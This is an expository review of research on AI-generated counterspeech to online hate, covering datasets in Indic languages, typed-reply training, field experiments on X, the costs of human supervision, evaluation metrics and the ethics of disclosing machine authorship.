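ChatGPT led in English but not in Bengali or Hindi. *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages* (Das, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first counterspeech dataset in these two languages. The team collected abusive tweets and had eleven native speakers write replies, producing 2,460 pairs in Bengali and 2,602 in Hindi. They fine-tuned several models on 70% of the data and compared them with zero-shot ChatGPT, which received a one-sentence request for counterspeech. Annotators rated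 50 replies from each model for suitability and said whether they would choose each reply to edit and use.

| Language | Model | Suitability | Share they would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | ChatGPT, zero-shot | 2.58 | 0.62 |
| Bengali | BanglaT5, fine-tuned | 3.74 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | ChatGPT, zero-shot | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | BLOOM, fine-tuned | 3.58 | 0.94 |

These gaps are large, but the comparison favoured the fine-tuned models. Suitability included how well a reply followed the project's writing guidelines. The fine-tuned models could learn these from the data, but ChatGPT's prompt did not mention them. The raters were also the project's own trained annotators. BLOOM's replies were repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.06 in Hindi compared with 0.75 for ChatGPT, so a volunteer using it to answer many posts would soon be posting near-copies.

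One problem with ChatGPT's replies was their length. Its Hindi replies were almost six times as long as BLOOM's, and annotators cut them by about 40% when editing them for posting.

When Das and colleagues translated the English CONAN-MT pairs into Bengali and fine-tuned models on those alone, suitability fell to between 1.02 and 1.17, which was worse than with no training at all. Pairs translated from Hindi gave 1.70 to 2.32. In the other direction, one model trained on translated Bengali pairs reached 3.86 in Hindi, higher than any model trained on the original Hindi data. Das and colleagues attribute the better transfer between Bengali and Hindi to their shared language family and cultural context. But the Bengali and Hindi sets also share writing guidelines and a source, Twitter, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of language itself.

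A small amount of original Bengali data made up much of the difference. Adding 200 original Bengali pairs to the translated English pairs used to train mT5, a multilingual model, raised BLEU-2 from 0.064 to 0.114. Training on the full Bengali set of about 1,700 pairs gave 0.117. BLEU-2 measures only word overlap, so human readers might still see a larger gap.

### Collecting replies by type

CrowdCounter provides training data for controlling the type of counterspeech a model writes. Saha and colleagues took 1,325 abusive Gab posts from HateXplain, leaving out those that contained little besides slurs. They asked three Mechanical Turk workers to answer each post, each with a different type of reply. The platform rejected replies of five words or fewer, replies with grammatical errors and close copies of common answers. After a trial task, 44 workers wrote about 3,400 replies, which are more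 varied than the older Gab and Reddit replies.

The six types are warning of consequences, shaming, empathy or affiliation, humour, contradiction and questions. The researchers excluded facts because Benesch and colleagues do not recommend them as a strategy. That makes ChatGPT's best result in the earlier study less useful, since facts were the type it produced most reliably.

The researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the data, with and without the type of counterspeech in the prompt. Naming the type raised BLEURT, their measure of relevance, in 21 of 24 combinations of model and type. Some of this gain is almost guaranteed, because they compared each typed reply with a human reply of the same type, so naming the type gave the model a clue about the reference.

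The effect on toxicity depended on the type of counterspeech requested. Asking for a warning lowered the toxicity score for all four models, with Llama 3's falling by 65% to 0.06. Asking for a question raised the score for all four, and Llama 3's rose by 88% to 0.30. The paper reports that toxicity fell for empathy and shaming, but this was true only of the two Llama models. Asking for empathy lowered both of their scores to 0.10, while the scores for DialoGPT and Flan-T5 rose slightly.

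Questions, which no model could produce zero-shot (type precision was under 0.1), became one of the easiest types, with fine-tuned DialoGPT reaching a precision of 0.92. The study used a different type classifier, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the change of classifier alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The new classifier also has faults, since it gave every model a precision of zero for shaming, whereas GPT-4, used as a second judge, found shaming in 27% to 43% of the same replies.

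### Newer models on hostile news comments

In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the Mukherjee group's classifiers to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They collected 853 offensive Twitter comments on news articles, each with another user's reply. The human replies averaged 0.13 for toxicity, compared with 0.057 for zero-shot GPT-3.5 and 0.039 for GPT-4. This is another result that doesn't fit a general rise in toxicity with model size. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

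Evaluators were asked to imagine that they had posted the offensive comment, and 77.4% of them found GPT-4's reply more convincing than the human one. They were crowd workers, not people who had posted such comments. The human replies were also a weak comparison, since 16% of them used hostile language. GPT-4's replies were more than twice as long as the human ones and much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.62 compared with 0.90. Many of GPT-4's replies were general appeals for respect that could have answered almost any comment.

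Human examples still changed the output of these models. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strategy and a few human replies to imitate, its diversity score rose to 0.78. Its toxicity score also rose, from 0.039 to 0.058, partly because the strategies they asked for included hostile language.

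## Deciding whether machines should write counterspeech

Saha and colleagues make their fullest case for machine-written replies in the slides for their 2024 talk. They argue that deleting a post violates freedom of speech, and that a suspended user may open a new account or move to another platform. Counterspeech requires neither deletion nor suspension, but good replies take a lot of effort, and inexperienced writers may get them wrong. NGO staff write the best replies but are "very expensive to hire". Reading so much abuse also wears on the people who answer it, and hate is growing too fast for people to answer all of it by hand. Saha and colleagues conclude that language models should generate the replies.

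The premise about deletion needs a limit because some posts are illegal, and EU rules give platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders it. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, see a larger role for counterspeech against hostile but legal posts. Their report came out of a 2025 workshop of 18 researchers and four practitioners from counterspeech organisations and the tech industry. They also warn that large numbers of machine-written replies could drown out real conversation, which would restrict speech in another way.

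The premise about volume holds only if every hateful post deserves an answer. If replies are mainly for the people reading along, answering a post that nobody sees is useless and may draw attention to it. A few well-placed replies could do more good than thousands of automatic ones.

### What supervision costs

The stated aim in the slides is to "generate automated counterspeech" once a platform detects hate speech. The papers are more cautious. CounterGeDi calls the work a "delicate task which requires human supervision" and describes a tool that suggests replies for counterspeakers to edit. The ethics statements of both main papers oppose "fully automatic pipelines" and call for counterspeakers to participate actively. In the 2024 paper, Saha and colleagues add that models are very unreliable, and mention chatbots that began producing hateful text when companies ran them without supervision.

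Both statements rest on how poor the models were at the time, so this reason for supervision weakens as models improve, but there are others. Obermaier and colleagues note that hate detectors classify Black Americans' speech as offensive more often than White Americans' speech. A fully automatic system would therefore reprimand some people who had said nothing hateful. Someone also has to take responsibility when a reply contains a false claim.

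Supervision takes back part of the time that the drafts save. Suppose a person needs *r* minutes to read a post and check the draft, *e* minutes to edit a usable draft and *w* minutes to write a reply from scratch. If the person edits a share *b* of the drafts and discards a share *d*, the average time per reply is

T = r + b·e + d·w

The CONAN operators took about eight minutes per reply. In the fourth round of Fanton and colleagues' project, reviewers edited 50% of the generated pairs and discarded 39%. If checking takes one minute and editing two (both assumed), and people replace discarded replies at the CONAN rate, the average time per reply is 1 + 1 + 3.1, or about 5.1 minutes, a saving of 36%. If checking takes three minutes, the saving falls to 11%. The edit and discard rates are a rough guide, since the reviewers were judging generated hate speech as well as replies, and the model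 was GPT-2. A better model would lower the discard rate, but someone would still have to check the reply to every post.

The distress is harder to reduce, because the supervisor still reads all the hate. In CounterGeDi, Saha and colleagues claim only that automation could reduce the mental toll "at least partially". *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites earlier research in which some people thought AI assistance could lighten the emotional burden and help them express themselves. In the same research, people were hesitant to use replies written entirely by AI because they felt they would lose their own voice.

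A better defence of suggestion tools is that they could get people who now stay silent to reply. Obermaier and colleagues cite a survey in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened, and another study in which the time needed to write a convincing message was a common barrier. More people replying would be a gain even if each expert saved little time. But these new users would also be the least able to check the suggestions, because someone who doesn't know how to answer a post will find it hard to notice a bad answer. Obermaier and colleagues also warn that users may accept suggestions without much thought.

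### Does counterspeech change behaviour?

In the literature review *Counterspeech*, Buerger (2024) points out that some platform executives promote counterspeech as a way to reduce hate without citing any evidence that it does. Experiments provide some evidence. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) answered racist posts on Twitter with humour, appeals to empathy or warnings that people the poster cared about could see the post. The appeals to empathy reduced racist hate speech. In a 2020 experiment by Siegel and Badaan, reminders of social norms reduced religious hate speech. On two Reddit forums, Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) ran a bot that answered personal attacks with disapproval, an appeal to norms or an appeal to empathy, and verbal aggression fell.

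In their 2023 review, Chung and colleagues write that counterspeech can make discussions less polarised and show support for victims. But they doubt that one strategy suits every situation and want researchers to test generated replies on live platforms.

### A field test of replies fitted to each post

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, carried out such a test on X (formerly Twitter). In June and July 2024 they searched for posts containing slurs and words such as "parasite", and checked by hand that the posts were hateful. They then assigned the posters at random to five groups. One group received no reply. Two received a fixed message written by people, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of consequences. The other two received replies that Meta's Llama 3 model had tailored to each post, with one group for each of the same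 two strategies. After exclusions, 2,664 users remained. Two weeks later, the researchers recorded who had deleted the original post and analysed up to 100 of the posts each user had made since the experiment began for them.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
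| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Llama 3, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Only the fixed warning did significantly better than no reply. Its recipients wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts, after adjustment for differences between users. Llama 3's appeals to empathy made users 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the post. Compared with the fixed messages, Llama 3's warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts per user, and its appeals to empathy raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points. None of the replies changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply, so the evidence that machine replies made users more toxic comes only from the comparison with fixed messages.

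Even the significant results are fragile. The main analysis makes 18 comparisons: four kinds of reply against no reply, and two machine replies against their fixed counterparts, on three outcomes each. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if replies had no effect. Four were significant, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048. A strict correction for 18 tests requires a p-value below 0.003, and none of the four is that low.

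The experiment also does not show why the machine replies did worse. The fixed messages were human-written and generic, while Llama 3's were machine-written and specific, so either difference could be responsible. A group that received human-written replies to their specific posts would have helped separate the two. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the machine text and felt deceived, but they did not ask the users. Obermaier and colleagues report this guess as a finding, writing that replies perceived as inauthentic provoked the backlash.

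In this experiment, people screened the hateful posts and checked every reply for tone, bias and cultural sensitivity. This is fairly close to what Saha and colleagues recommend, but the replies still did not work. One difference is that researchers checked the replies, whereas a suggestion tool would let counterspeakers rework each draft in their own voice.

The results also conflict with those of Hangartner and colleagues, whose messages were the model for the fixed replies. Empathy worked in the earlier experiment, but here both kinds of empathetic reply were followed by fewer deletions. The difference for the fixed messages narrowly missed significance. Bär and colleagues think X may have become more hostile since then, leaving users with less to fear from misbehaving. If so, a strategy that works on a platform one year may fail there a few years later.

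Machine replies did better at reducing engagement with hateful tweets. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 automatic replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. The replies reduced user engagement, by over 20% for tweets with at least ten views. This matters if the aim is to limit the spread of hate, but it does not show that the people who wrote or read the tweets changed their minds.

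Defenders of machine replies can also cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for months. No volunteer has time for thousands of long, patient conversations. But the study's participants had agreed to talk and had described their beliefs to the chatbot, whereas someone who posts hate on X gets a single reply they never asked for.

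### Replies that people judge persuasive

Most other studies measure what people think of a reply. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a version of Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 set-ups, some of which gave the model earlier messages in the conversation or the user's past comments. Crowd workers then rated 20 replies from each of seven set-ups. One group of 2,444 workers saw only the comment and the reply, while another 2,353 also saw the context.

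In the first group, the workers rated replies from the model given the conversation and ten of the user's past comments as more adequate than the baseline's and more likely to persuade the commenter to return to civil discussion. In the second group, only the set-up given just the conversation was significantly better than the baseline at persuading the commenter. Agreement among the workers was poor. Four other set-ups, all fine-tuned, scored worse than the baseline on almost everything, although their replies seemed less artificial. An earlier version of the work, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025), gave a more positive summary and did not mention in its abstract that many set-ups made replies worse.

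These results do not directly contradict the experiment on X, because the two teams use "contextualized" differently. Bär and colleagues call a reply contextualized if it is written for the particular post. Cima and colleagues call such a reply generic, because their baseline model is also given the comment it is answering. Their result therefore concerns the benefit of additional context, which Llama 3 did not have in the experiment on X. It also relies on workers' guesses about how somebody else would react, and most of the comments were obscene or insulting rather than attacks on a group.

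The workers' ratings are relevant to tone control. The workers judged replies dominated by anger significantly less persuasive than others. Joyful replies also scored low, especially for steering the conversation back to civility, and joy was the emotion that CounterGeDi raised most successfully.

### Can a machine judge the replies?

If automatic scores could predict which replies work, researchers could test thousands of them without exposing anyone to hate. Cima and colleagues ranked their seven set-ups by automatic scores, such as word overlap, readability and toxicity, and compared this ranking with those of the two groups of workers. They used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of set-ups that two rankings put in the same order. Seven set-ups make 21 pairs, so

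τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 21

The two groups of workers agreed on 17 of the 21 pairs (τ = 0.62). The automatic ranking matched that of the workers who saw the context on only six (τ = −0.43). A random ranking would do at least that badly about one time in eight, so this is not good evidence that high scores indicate bad replies, but it is a reason not to choose a system by these scores alone.

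A language model used as a judge could also consider meaning. Cima and colleagues cite recent work on such judges for counterspeech but write that human validation of contextualised replies remains limited. Even a judge that reproduced the workers' ratings perfectly would only predict opinions. To learn whether the replies it rates highest change behaviour, researchers would have to post them and track how users behave afterwards, as Bär and colleagues did.

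### What generating text leaves out

Obermaier and colleagues divide counterspeech into four stages: noticing the hate, deciding to act, writing the reply and dealing with what follows. A text generator mainly helps with writing the reply. Experienced counterspeakers often say that finding the most harmful posts is a major difficulty, since nobody can read everything. They may also face abuse after replying, and a tool that helps them post more replies could expose them to more of it. Filters for abusive responses, or help with documenting harassment, might help them more than another draft would.

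Obermaier and colleagues also criticise researchers for mostly evaluating the replies themselves instead of testing their effect on an audience. The researchers' data cover few languages and rarely include the images and memes that carry much online hate. Mukherjee's group has partly filled the language gap with its Bengali and Hindi data, but its two main studies use only English text.

### Disclosure and borrowed identities

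Bär and colleagues gave their accounts unisex English names and posted remarks about sunsets from them, so that they would look like ordinary users. They told participants about the experiment only after it had ended, and 15 then withdrew. An ethics board had approved the design. The operators of a permanent system run the same way would normally have no such point at which to tell people.

Hiding that a machine wrote a reply is a particular problem for counterspeech, which is partly meant to show readers that other people object. Ten replies from one program give readers no evidence of what the community thinks, and they mislead readers if they appear to come from ten people.

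The main argument against disclosure is that it may make replies less effective. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-generated and AI-assisted messages as less empathetic than purely human ones. But if hidden machine replies became common, human counterspeakers would be easier to dismiss. Obermaier and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew X well were more likely to take accounts they disagreed with for bots, and such suspicions would then often be right.

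Human supervision helps here because someone who reads a draft, edits it and posts it under their own name is stating their own view, much as a politician does with a speechwriter's text. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much machine help should require a label. A sensible minimum would be to label any reply that no person has read and endorsed before it is posted.

A label would not excuse a false claim of identity, such as ChatGPT's "I am a Muslim" in the 2024 study. The claim implies that a member of the group is speaking from experience. If readers discover that it is false, they have a reason to doubt the next Muslim who writes the same thing truthfully. The best defence is that the sentence is only a draft, which a Muslim could post truthfully, but this works only if the tool has information about who is using it. A safer tool would therefore leave out claims of membership unless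 the user had asked for them.

Obermaier and colleagues propose that machines help with logical arguments and point out contradictions, while people provide empathy and solidarity. This would prevent most cases of machines claiming identities they don't have, but there is little evidence for this division of work. On X, human-written appeals to empathy did little better than Llama 3's. Machine-written arguments can also be persuasive without being accurate. In a 2025 study of political conversations that Obermaier and colleagues describe, about one in three checkable claims by the most persuasive model was false. A supervisor would have to check the facts in each draft before posting it, and checking a factual reply could take longer than writing it.
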